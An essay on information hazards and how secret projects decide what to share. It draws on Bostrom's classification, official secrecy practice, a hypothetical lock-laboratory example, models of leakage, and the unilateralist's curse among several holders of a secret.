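# Information Hazards and Selective Sharing by Secret Projects

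## What an information hazard is and why secret projects need outsiders

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Working plans for a weapon are an obvious example, and a family's holiday dates are a minor one, since a burglar could use them. People who hold such information often try to keep it within a closed group, and governments, firms and private bodies all run projects this way. But a closed group still needs outsiders, because it lacks facts that other people have and makes mistakes that only an outsider may notice. Whenever it asks for help, it may reveal part of what it meant to protect.

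Philosophers have described what makes true information dangerous. Most of the terms used in practice are older and come from official secrecy, since governments have long had to decide who may know what.

### Bostrom's definition and its limits

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that true information, if it spreads or might spread, will do harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". His examples range from the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen to film spoilers.

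An information hazard differs from misinformation in that the information is true. If a report wrongly declares a carcinogenic drug safe, people may die of it, but the harm comes from the error and a correction can stop it. A true account of how to do something dangerous has no error to correct, and nobody can make readers forget it once they have understood it. Bostrom acknowledges that the danger sometimes comes from knowing only part of the truth, in which case the best response is to supply the rest. He excludes commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, because the harm comes from the order and not from anything the listeners learn.

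The definition also covers risks that never turn into harm. In its guide to the concept, the research organisation Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology, where publication can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. It proposes the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" for when nobody can name a specific way the information would do damage, and advises against applying the label to, say, all biological research. It also corrects the common mistake of reserving the term for facts that hurt the person who learns them. Such facts exist, but in the graver cases one person learns something and other people are harmed as a result.

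The harm a piece of information does depends a lot on who learns it. Bostrom points out that when the police discover where a criminal is hiding, this is an information hazard for the criminal, while everyone else may be glad of it. A claim that a fact is hazardous is therefore incomplete unless it says who would learn the fact and who would likely be harmed. Secret projects can benefit from selective sharing because the harm varies with the recipient. If a fact did equal damage whoever knew it, its holder could only publish it or keep it from everyone.

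Bostrom's definition is broader in one respect than a secret project needs. It includes what he calls intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival firm will obtain a company's knowledge and weaken its competitive position, so a soft-drink recipe counts as an information hazard to the company that owns it. For secret projects, the useful definition covers only information whose release could injure people other than its keeper. The keeper of such information risks other people's safety, often without their knowledge, while a company that publishes its own recipe risks its own money.

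People who keep secrets have a motive to call embarrassing information dangerous, because danger is a more acceptable reason for secrecy. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), President Obama's order on classified information, forbids US officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. These prohibitions suggest that some officials had been tempted to classify information for these reasons.

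### The vocabulary of secrecy

A secret project is a group that restricts what outsiders may learn about its work. It must first decide what information to keep secret. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a study of the American system, distinguishes classification, which identifies the information that needs protection, from security, which protects it with guards, safes and personnel checks. Quist complains that some agencies have put growing effort into security while neglecting classification. A project that hopes to share anything should put classification first, because if its members haven't worked out which facts are dangerous, they can only withhold everything or guess what is safe to share.

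A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to receive secret information. It does not entitle the person to see any particular piece of it. Executive Order 13526 also requires the person to have signed a nondisclosure agreement and to have a need to know, which means that people receive only the information their task requires. A physicist with the highest clearance therefore has no right to see the files of a programme in which they have no role.

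The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *need-to-know*, describes need to know as a decision by an authorised holder of information that a prospective recipient requires access to it. This arrangement is inherently awkward because a sound decision depends on both the holder's knowledge of the secret and the applicant's knowledge of the task.

A compartment is a subgroup whose information is closed to other members of the same project. In American official usage, the word also means the system that controls access. The executive order provides for a strong version, the special access program, which officials may set up only if the law requires it or if they find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and the ordinary rules for its classification level are not enough. The number of people with access is supposed to stay "reasonably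 small". In practice, a compartment can grow to include most of an organization. *A Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA* (CIA, 1977) reported that 86% of the agency's employees were approved to see communications intelligence, the product of intercepted messages, and 60% were approved for the compartment that held aerial and satellite reconnaissance.

A link is any permitted path by which information passes between two closed groups, or between a closed group and an outsider. A weekly telephone call is a link, and so is a consultant who visits both sides. A group can alter the information before passing it on. A glossary extract in the CIA's *Draft DCID No. 1/XX, Compartmentation* (1978) defines sanitization as editing a report so that it can go to more readers without revealing its sources or methods.

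Exposure depends on how many people learn the hazardous information, how much of it they learn, and how long it can spread from them. The executive order limits exposure even in emergencies. When there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify for it, but the agency's procedures must limit both the amount disclosed and the number of recipients. The information stays classified afterwards. The order thus allows for cases where a secret has to go to an outsider, and it limits the exposure instead of forbidding it.

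### What closure keeps out

Secrecy limits what a project learns from outsiders as well as what they learn from it. The CIA study opens with the most damaging American example, the handling of decrypted Japanese communications before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. US Army and Navy units with 674 staff between them were decrypting the messages, but an agreement of June 1941 named only nine people to receive them, essentially the top civilian and military officials concerned with national security. The commanders in Hawaii did not regularly see the decrypts, and nobody combined the separate messages into a meaningful whole or compared them with information from other sources. The study attributes the surprise "in no small measure" to this handling. We can only guess whether the commanders would have drawn the right conclusion from the decrypts, but they had little chance to try.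 The people kept out were on the same side and within the same government, and a project that also excludes outsiders can expect to miss more.

Closure also discourages criticism, a loss that is harder to see than a missing document. According to the same study, analysts who know they lack access to secret material on a subject are often more diffident about giving their views, and a colleague can make this worse by telling them they don't have all the clearances. The evidence for how common this was is mixed. The CIA's researchers surveyed 163 employees, and 73% said they had not been denied codeword information, but detailed interviews with people who worked closely with the compartments suggested more serious problems. The interviews probably deserve more weight, because the survey sample was not random and respondents were unlikely to know they had been denied a report if the compartment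 had hidden its existence from them.

*Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (Borpujari, 2021) reviews studies of commercial firms that support the same conclusion. Firms that worried most about protecting their knowledge searched more narrowly for outside knowledge and entered fewer kinds of formal collaboration. Even among firms that did look outside, internal protections made it harder to recognise and absorb what they found. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a firm with little to learn from others loses little by being secretive. Still, secrecy could plausibly have these effects, because people who are not allowed to describe a problem will have trouble recognising its solution in someone else's work.

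There is also an argument for secrecy. *Secret Innovation*, a paper by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the US Naval War College, observes that small, secretive teams in national security agencies conceived satellites, lithium-iodine batteries and the internet. The paper presents a mathematical model in which research teams can choose secrecy or publicity while they test and prototype an idea. In the model, secrecy helps risky projects with large possible rewards get through this early phase, whereas managers in open institutions refuse to approve the pilot work. The three inventions are successes picked in hindsight, and secret failures would be much harder to list. Still, the argument is a fair warning against treating secrecy as purely harmful. It applies more to the start of a project than to later stages, when the prototype has to work in conditions its designers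 don't control.

Secrecy is not worth the trouble for most true information, including most that is mildly hazardous. Bostrom holds that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. The hard cases are projects that can be neither completely open nor completely isolated, because their secret would do serious harm if everyone had it and their work will fail without outside contributors.

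Secret projects still have to decide what to share, with whom, by what path and for how long. Borpujari's later history of the wartime atomic bomb project, *Adaptive Secrecy in the Making of the Atomic Bomb*, describes managers who kept revising these decisions as the work changed. Gustafsson's *How covert innovation can work in practice* summarises one of its findings, that people outside the core secret could do their jobs without the protected content if they received enough technical background.

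How long information needs to stay secret depends on the subject. Quist notes that plans for a military operation usually need secrecy only for a limited time, since after the operation the enemy knows most of what mattered. Rifle designs become less sensitive as better rifles replace them. Designs for crude nuclear weapons stay sensitive, because an obsolete weapon would serve a terrorist group about as well as a modern one.

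### The lock laboratory

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory of 100 people, divided into five groups of 20, has found a cheap way to defeat a safety lock used all over the world. The laboratory is designing a repair, but to finish it, the designers need answers from the companies that make the lock.

Suppose first that the laboratory publishes everything at once, so the makers and the thieves learn the method on the same day. A thief can use it that night, while the makers need months to test a new part, manufacture it and get it into locks already on people's doors. Until then, anyone who relies on the lock is worse off than before the announcement.

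If the laboratory instead tells nobody, its designers can buy locks and take them apart, but they cannot see the makers' drawings. They do not know which other models share the weak part, or whether the makers have changed the alloy since last year. A repair that works on the bench may jam in cold weather, and the laboratory has nobody with twenty years' experience of the lock to warn of this. Reports that thieves have begun to use the same method may reach the makers but not the laboratory. The laboratory also cannot fit a new part to anyone's door, so it must eventually tell the makers something.

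Counting exposure in person-months helps compare the options between these two. Suppose the repair takes six months. If all 100 members of the laboratory know the method throughout, the exposure is 600 person-months. If only one group of 20 knows it, the figure falls to 120. Telling ten engineers at the makers on the first day adds 60, while telling them at the start of the last month adds only 10. The count is crude because it gives the same weight to someone who has only heard that a weakness exists as to someone who could open the lock, and it assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk. But it shows that the date of a disclosure can matter as much as the number of people who hear it.

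Once most of the locks have the new part, the method is of little use to a thief, and the need for secrecy largely ends. Before then, the designers have to decide how to word their first question to an engineer. An engineer who does not know why they are asking may answer a slightly different question from the one that matters. If they explain the reason, the engineer can give a better answer, but one more person will know how to defeat the lock.

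## Bostrom's classification of information hazards

Bostrom classifies information hazards both by how the information reaches people, which he calls the transfer mode, and by the kind of harm that follows. He therefore has separate names for the different things a lock laboratory could reveal when it first questions an engineer. If the designers attach a drawing, the engineer learns how to defeat the lock. If they ask only how much force one small part can bear, the engineer may guess that this part is the weak one. Even a vague question about the lock's history reveals that somebody is studying it.

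### The six transfer modes

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Such details save the recipient work. *Can knowledge hurt you*, a 2025 video script by Liu and Writer (a pen name), gives the example of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. In the 1990s someone anonymously posted online a simpler way to make fentanyl, and illegal laboratories used it to produce much more of the drug. Liu and Writer count this among the causes of the present overdose crisis.

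An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely showing that something can be done can also create a hazard, because rivals then know that their own attempt isn't hopeless and are more likely to make one.

An attention hazard can arise from information that is already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm, and anything that marks a few of them as promising shortens the search. The better defenders focus their discussions on their worst weaknesses, the more an attacker can learn from those discussions. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give two historical cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred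 that they thought the weapons useful, and it developed and used its own in the Second World War. Al-Qaeda began a biological programme because Americans were worried about bioterrorism. Both programmes probably had other motives too, but the renunciation and the public worry could encourage them without revealing any technical detail.

Some authors leave out references to published work because they are concerned about attention hazards. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), the biologist Kevin Esvelt deliberately gave no citations for one paragraph, reasoning that every link to public but hazardous details makes them a little easier for everyone to find. As a result, readers cannot check the paragraph's claims.

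The remaining modes depend less on what a message states. A template hazard arises when people imitate an example, often without noticing. A competitor may copy the way a firm organises its work, and a child may copy a delinquent friend. A signaling hazard arises when communicating indirectly reveals something about the sender. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks because their colleagues might take them for cranks too, which leaves important subjects unstudied. For a secret project, the fact at risk of exposure is usually what it is working on. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented. A vivid description can trigger mental processes that the same facts in dry prose would not.

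### Kinds of harm

Bostrom's list of harmful effects has 27 entries in six groups.

| Group | Hazards in the group | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Competitiveness, enemy, intellectual property, commitment, knowing-too-much | A burglar learns when a house will be empty |
| Risks to social organization and markets | Norm, information asymmetry, unveiling, recognition | Buyers who cannot judge used cars refuse to pay the price of a good one |
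| Risks of irrationality and error | Ideological, distraction and temptation, role model, biasing, de-biasing, neuropsychological, information-burying | Lawyers hide an incriminating document among masses of irrelevant ones |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | Psychological reaction, disappointment, spoiler, mindset, belief-constituted value, embarrassment | A football fan hears the score before watching the match |
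| Risks from information technology systems | Information system, infrastructure failure, infrastructure misuse, artificial intelligence | A later government uses an inherited database against its opponents |
| Risks from development | Development | Basic research in physics leads to nuclear weapons |

The adversarial group matters most to secret projects. An enemy hazard is the risk that information will make an enemy stronger. Bostrom stresses that a state's own research can create this hazard, because a spy can copy the plans for a new weapon. He suggests that the United States might choose not to pursue electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do. A competitiveness hazard can arise without any wish to harm anyone, as when one job applicant gets a job over another by knowing more.

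In a commitment hazard, the person who learns something is harmed by learning it. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold cannot tell when to swerve, so the opponent, if rational, gives way. Taking off the blindfold would give the driver more information but weaken their position. Similarly, an engineer who has never seen the laboratory's drawing can credibly refuse to hand it over.

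Knowledge can also make its holder a target, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard. In 1932 Stalin's wife apparently killed herself, and Soviet officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors refused to sign the false certificate. A court later sentenced them to death in a trial allegedly about something else. An outside adviser to a secret project may have their own reasons to learn as little as possible about it.

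Some of the effects on markets and social norms also bear on how a closed group deals with outsiders. One is the information asymmetry hazard, which can be seen in the used car market. Owners of bad cars are keener to sell than owners of good ones, and buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer a low price and the good cars stay off the market. A secret project could face the same problem when it asks for help, because it can't let the other side inspect what it has. The other side may then assume that the project is hiding something bad and turn down an arrangement that would have benefited both.

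An unveiling hazard arises when a useful arrangement depends on shared ignorance. Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly have reason to behave well as long as they expect another round. If they know which round is the last, each gains by cheating in it. Since both can foresee this, neither has a reason to behave well in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two closed groups with a temporary link would face this problem if only the hope of further exchanges kept them honest.

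A norm hazard is the risk that true information will upset expectations on which a good norm depends. People do well by being honest in a society with little corruption, but accurate news that others are taking bribes can make honesty a losing strategy. Bostrom also counts information cascades as norm hazards. In his example, hundreds of fans driving to a music festival reach a junction with wrecked signs, and each driver's hunch about the way has a two-thirds chance of being right. The first two cars turn right. The third driver's hunch is to go left, but two turns to the right outweigh one hunch, so this driver follows, and so does everyone behind. The chance that the first two drivers were both wrong is one in nine (1/3 × 1/3), and in that case every fan gets lost. If thick fog had kept drivers from seeing the car in front, about two thirds of the fans would have arrived. A project that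 consults several outsiders has reason to collect their opinions separately, to avoid such a cascade.

The risk of embarrassment can harm a secret project's internal work. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings. The quality of debate also seemed to fall.

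A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field will lead to dangerous capabilities, regardless of who the current rivals are. For example, many early twentieth-century physicists entered physics for the joy of discovery, and some of them ended up complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### One finding, two axes

The laboratory's drawing is data no matter who holds it, but the harm depends on the holder. If a thief has it, it is an enemy hazard to everyone who relies on the lock. If a rival lock company uses it to win customers, it is a competitiveness hazard to the maker. The engineer who receives it faces a knowing-too-much hazard, because thieves now have a reason to threaten the engineer. If the method is so easy that almost anyone could use it, the finding is also a development hazard.

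The same burglary can also result from different modes of information transfer. A thief may copy the drawing, or may read that a cheap method exists and rediscover it. Another may notice that the laboratory is buying one model of lock in bulk and start taking that model apart. Film of a door opening in seconds might tempt people who would have ignored a written account. Other groups might use the laboratory's way of searching for weak parts on different locks, without learning what was wrong with this one.

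Mode and effect vary separately, so a measure that blocks one mode may leave the same harm possible through another. If the laboratory publishes a warning with the drawing blacked out, readers don't get the data, but they still learn that a cheap method exists, and a competent thief knows that it is worth looking for. A cryptographic proof that the method works would have the same weakness. Deleting the whole warning would also remove the idea, but only if nobody noticed the deletion.

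Removing information can reveal that it is important. In 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, a general account of how its scientists had built the atomic bomb. According to Liu and Writer, the second public edition omitted a few sentences from the first about an effect that had nearly prevented the reactors at Hanford from operating. Soviet researchers compared the editions and concluded that the effect must be important. Trying to suppress information can also attract people who would otherwise have ignored it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

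Redaction can also hinder defenders more than attackers. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they published their papers but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because no treatment existed. Readers still learned of an apparently untreatable poison, while few other groups could work on an antitoxin or check the claim. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The researchers had at least decided to withhold the sequence before publication. Lewis and colleagues think secrecy imposed at a late stage can be worse, because a public dispute over whether to release information draws attention to it and shows attackers what experts fear.

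### Leakage and technological lead

In discussing enemy hazard, Bostrom considers how fast a secret project should work. A state that leads in military technology might expect faster research to make it safer because, although its discoveries will eventually leak, a steady stream of new ones would keep it a few steps ahead.

Bostrom objects that the rate of leakage may depend on the size of the lead. Perhaps a country can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond what its rival already has. If so, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rival, so the gap stays the same and both sides sooner get weapons that make war more destructive. He doesn't say why secrets would leak faster when the lead is larger, but a rival that is further behind plausibly has more to gain from each theft and will put more effort into spying.

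He gives no equation, though a simple one shows how much depends on the way leakage grows. Let the leader advance by *r* generations of weapons per decade, and the rival by *s* through its own research. Suppose that leaks give the rival a further *c* generations per decade for each generation it lags behind. If *G* is the gap, then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = r - s - cG$$

and the gap settles at (*r* − *s*)/*c*. With *r* = 2, *s* = 1 and *c* = 1, it settles at one generation. The rival then advances at two generations per decade, the same pace as the leader, and owes half of its progress to leaks. If the leader doubles its pace to four, the gap widens to three generations, but the rival ends up advancing at four as well. So on this assumption faster research does buy a larger lead, at the cost of a rival that arms twice as fast. For the lead to stay fixed, as in Bostrom's example, leakage has to rise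 very steeply beyond some point. Which assumption is closer to reality is an empirical question, and he presents no data on it.

The case for haste weakens further if there is a limit to how good a weapon can get. Bostrom suggests that the hydrogen bomb may be close to that limit for deterrence. Once the leader reaches the limit, it cannot improve further and the others catch up. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should therefore advance at the slowest pace that keeps its lead acceptable at every point. On this reasoning, a country with overwhelming conventional forces might be unwise to hurry towards a fission bomb that its enemies could not have built for many years.

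The leakage argument requires the leader to know how far behind its rivals are, which can be difficult. Many scientists joined the American bomb project because they feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. The fear turned out to be unfounded, but Bostrom accepts that it was reasonable given what they knew when the project began. Richard Feynman, one of the physicists involved, later thought that he had been right to join but should have reconsidered once it was clear that Germany could be defeated without the bomb. A project that took the leakage argument seriously would have to keep checking on its rivals and slow down once it no longer had a reason to hurry.

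The argument also holds in peacetime. If the lock laboratory finds a second and third way to defeat locks before the makers have fixed the first, thieves have more to gain from breaking into the laboratory's files, and nobody's door is any safer.

### What the classification leaves open

The categories overlap, as Bostrom partly admits. He describes commitment hazards as sometimes enemy hazards and sometimes competitiveness hazards, and marks embarrassment as mixed. He calls the line between development hazards and adversarial risks "somewhat vague". A technology that strengthens a particular rival poses an adversarial risk, and one that almost anyone could abuse is a development hazard, but many technologies do both. The paper is also inconsistent about artificial intelligence hazard, which its summary table lists under information system hazards. In the text, Bostrom declines to count it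 as one except in special cases, such as a virus that infects an AI's operating system. These problems would matter to anyone who tried to count hazards by type, but they matter little to someone who uses the list as a set of reminders, where one finding can match several entries.

A more serious gap is that the scheme doesn't measure how large a hazard is, so a spoiled film and a stolen pathogen sequence appear in the same list. Lewis and colleagues partly fill this gap by asking how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available. If a harmful project needs several pieces, the most hazardous is the one that is hardest to discover, which may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. The size of the hazard also depends on who could use the information. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, but one person can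 exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

Lewis and colleagues apply these ideas to two cases that look alike in Bostrom's terms. The first is the botulinum toxin, where the worst they expect is a new weapon of terror, because past weapons programmes had trouble spreading even very lethal toxins to large numbers of people. The second is a 2001 experiment in which Australian researchers found that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and a smallpox virus that the vaccine did not stop could threaten civilisation. Lewis and colleagues conclude that publishing needs a stronger justification in the mousepox case. Their judgement is informed but qualitative, and they advise caution where the size of a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it.

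Bostrom offers no policy conclusion either, saying that one would be beyond the paper's scope. He ends by describing two opposed attitudes without choosing between them. Societies could think harder about which areas of knowledge to promote and which to impede, or they could remain loyal to free inquiry and accept that it sometimes does harm. He adds that perhaps the strongest reason for refusing all exceptions to openness is itself an information hazard, because norms of truth-seeking are fragile and people may stop following them when they see others make convenient exceptions.

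### Harm to the hearer and harm to others

Later writers separate information that harms the person who learns it from information that harms other people if it spreads. Liu and Writer take their version from a 2020 lecture by Anders Sandberg, a Future of Humanity Institute researcher who co-wrote the biotechnology paper. Direct hazards, such as a disturbing post, are inherently harmful to the person who learns them. Other hazards harm that person only by disrupting a state of mind, as a spoiler does for a reader who wants to be surprised. External hazards enable someone to cause wider harm, through malice or incompetence.

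The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word "exfohazard" for external hazards. Fiction had linked "infohazard" with cursed knowledge, and in ordinary speech a hazard is something a person would want to avoid. Instructions for a weapon do not fit this picture, because they do not harm the reader and may even be useful to them, while everyone else would prefer that the reader not have them. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* suggests "knowledge hazard" and "direct information hazard" as names for the kind that harms the knower.

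The two kinds need different protection. A content warning works against a direct hazard, because the person at risk can stop reading. It is useless against an exfohazard, because the people who would do harm want to read on, and it may even attract them. Secret projects deal mainly with exfohazards. The same information can be both kinds of hazard, though. The lock company's engineer, once told of the method, can use it to harm others and may also be harmed because of it.

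### Objections to the concept

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but people usually have to decide whether to share information before they know if it is true. *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*, a 2023 forum post, proposes that most supposed information hazards are only "infohazardous if true", and probably false. Typical examples are untested ideas for building dangerous technologies. Someone with such an idea has a reason to keep quiet either way, because the idea is either dangerous or wrong. But others who notice the silence may conclude that the idea works, or that its holder is foolish enough to believe it does. In the case of the botulinum papers, if the later laboratories were right, much of the alarming information was false, so it was never an information hazard by Bostrom's definition.

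*Information hazards are risks, typically viewed ex ante*, a contribution to an online discussion of the term, replies that a hazard is a risk, which people have to judge beforehand. This accounts for true findings that turn out to be safe, but not for false ones, which can also do harm. A commenter on the fork hazards post gives the example of the many European expeditions that searched for the Northwest Passage, a route that did not exist as they imagined it.

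Other critics accept the definition but object to its effects when a community uses it. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) discusses researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Beren joined the field in favour of keeping dangerous ideas private and changed his mind after watching the practice. His main objection is that secrecy removes feedback, because someone who considers an idea too dangerous to share cannot learn from others that it is wrong or old. He reports that people told him several times that they had insights they thought might greatly advance AI. When he finally heard these insights, they were ideas that had been published years earlier, with mixed results.

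This is partly because researchers rarely publish their failures. A simple idea that is missing from the literature may look new even though several doctoral students have tried it and given up. Someone who plans to keep the idea secret has little reason to search the literature at length, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

Beren adds that people have a perverse incentive to claim they hold dangerous knowledge, because the claim makes them look both brilliant and responsible and nobody can disprove it without seeing the idea. Leaders can use such a claim to avoid questions about their decisions, keep colleagues from sharing what they know, or threaten whistleblowers. A similar complaint about government secrecy long predates the AI debate. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote in an essay on national security that access to deeper secrets brings higher status among insiders and that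 many of them owe most of their power to it.

The breadth of Bostrom's definition makes this kind of abuse easier. In casual use, "information hazard" suggests something everybody should want kept quiet. Under Bostrom's definition, information qualifies if its spread would leave somebody worse off, and that somebody could be a manager who has hidden an accident. The manager can use the term for its alarming sense and, if challenged, say they meant the technical one.

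Beren draws on his own experience in one field. He gives no names and does not count how often the alarm was false, so his account shows that these failures happen but gives little indication of how common they are. He still thinks that someone who found a way to train AI systems a hundred times faster should generally not share it. For lesser cases, he proposes a demanding test. People should call an idea hazardous only with strong evidence that it advances AI capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, works on real systems at scale, and is not already reasonably known in the field. The idea should also have no bearing on safety.

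The demand for a working demonstration is the weakest part of this test. Lewis and colleagues point out that a dangerous project may need several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to find may achieve nothing until someone has the others. A full-scale test of that piece alone would therefore make it look harmless. The demand also works badly in other fields. The lock laboratory can prove its claim by opening a lock on its own bench, but biologists who suspected they had found a way to make a virus more lethal would have to make the virus to prove it.

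## Deciding whether to withhold information

A project that has identified what kind of hazard a finding is still has to decide what to do with it. The lock laboratory's drawing would help thieves, but the makers need it to repair the lock, so the designers have to weigh one use against the other before they decide who may see it.

### Responses other than secrecy

Secrecy is one of several responses that Bostrom lists. The holder of hazardous information can do nothing, which he thinks is often right, or can accept the risk and in some cases insure against it. People can also put less effort into finding certain things out, as when someone avoids reviews of a film to keep it a surprise. Sometimes a change of policy makes the information harmless. Insurance markets work badly when patients and insurers know different things about the patients' health, but publicly funded universal health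 care solves this without hiding anything. If the harm comes from distraction or bias, presenting the information in a different format may be enough. If the harm comes from people knowing only part of the truth, the holder can release the rest. For example, if the laboratory's warning leads people to replace sound locks, the laboratory could publish a list of the safe models, though thieves would then know to try the others.

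A holder can also release part of a finding. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes eight grades of publication in AI research, from the mere idea through a detailed paper and trained models to a ready-made product. The lower the grade, the more skill a misuser needs to supply the rest. Whether to withhold is therefore a separate question for each part of a finding, and the answers can differ.

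### The case for withholding

When milder responses won't do, the case for keeping a piece of information back has four premises:

1. Releasing it would raise the expected harm.
2. The people who would do the harm would not soon find it anyway.
3. Withholding it would really delay them.
4. The harm averted is greater than the loss to defenders and to science.

People who doubt that publishing a scientific finding would cause harm usually argue that most attackers could not use it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) accepts that this often limits the damage, since an attacker has to notice the research, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. But it argues that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Which attackers fall in this zone depends on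 what the holder releases, since an original insight helps skilled groups and working software helps unskilled ones.

Information can help an attacker even if it isn't a full set of instructions. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter on American classification practice hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists ten ways this may happen. For example, a rival may learn which methods fail, or that its own measurements were right. The chapter cites an estimate that a warhead that cost the United States about $10 million to develop would cost an adversary $2 million if the adversary knew which approach had worked. Like designs for crude nuclear weapons, some uranium enrichment methods stay secret even though the Soviet Union mastered them long ago, because they would help countries that have not. Still, a holder who cannot describe anyone able to use the information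 but unable to discover it independently has not shown that release would do harm.

### Whether others would find it anyway

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared people would use the program to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. People in many fields similarly argue that one group's restraint achieves nothing because someone else will publish soon.

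Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that others will publish anyway. If every group relies on it, every group publishes, even those that would have preferred that everyone stay silent. They propose asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This rule suits a journal or a professional body, which can influence the whole field. It is less convincing for a lone laboratory. If nine other groups plan to publish next month, its silence protects people for a month at most, unless it uses that month to persuade the others to stay silent too.

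They do count the chance that attackers will discover the information themselves or get it from one another, but they warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could do the work unaided, but many other wrongdoers could not. Rebuilding something from a published paper is also easier than having the original idea, so the Brown students' success does not show that a malicious group would have succeeded without OpenAI's paper.

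The leaders of the wartime atomic bomb project used a rough test to decide what to put in the Smyth Report. They allowed anything that 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. The FAS chapter turns this into a general threshold of 15 scientist-years. The threshold assumes that the scientific principles are known and the remaining work is routine. It also assumes a competent team, so information cleared for publication under it may still save a weaker attacker several years of failure.

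### Whether withholding delays anyone

Secrets tend to come out eventually, but a delay can be enough. The lock makers need only six months. The FAS chapter mentions a larger case, in which classification and other controls slowed the uranium enrichment programmes of Brazil and South Africa. This reportedly gave leaders who opposed nuclear weapons time to gain power and end the programmes.

Delaying release is harder when several people hold the same information, because any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that such information is released too often even when all the holders mean well. Each wants to release it only if that would do more good than harm, but has to estimate the effects and may be wrong. The holder with the most favourable estimate then decides the outcome. The paper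 calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the goods.

Suppose that five people hold information that ought to stay secret, and that each has a probability of 0.1 of wrongly favouring release, independently of the others. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. For *N* holders who each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance of release is

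$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If 20 people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release a piece of information, the chance that at least one releases it is 88%. Each person's chance of error is lower when release would be more harmful, since people seldom mistake a disaster for a benefit. In a simple model, each holder's estimate is the true value of release plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each holder has a 16% chance of judging release to be good. With four such holders, release is about as likely as not.

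These figures hold only if people's errors are independent. Five colleagues who have read the same reports and argued about them together will tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgements always agreed, the chance of release in the first example would be 10%, the same as for one person.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible historical case. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite set policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it, judging that the benefit of public scrutiny outweighed the help they would give to countries that wanted the bomb. Whether they were wrong is still debatable, but the four governments' restraint could not stop them from publishing.

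The curse also works in reverse. If release needs everyone's consent, one mistaken objector can block it. Suppose that each of the five holders also has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing the release of useful information. The rule they follow then makes a large difference:

| Rule for five holders | Chance of releasing harmful information | Chance of withholding useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Any holder may release it | 41% | 0.001% |
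| One chosen holder decides | 10% | 10% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote does best overall in this example, but requiring unanimity could still be better if wrongly releasing the information would do vast harm and withholding it would do little.

### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who hold a piece of information become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer releases or blocks too much. The most obvious way to follow it is to share their evidence and reasoning with each other. This may reveal that one of them has missed something, but people often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

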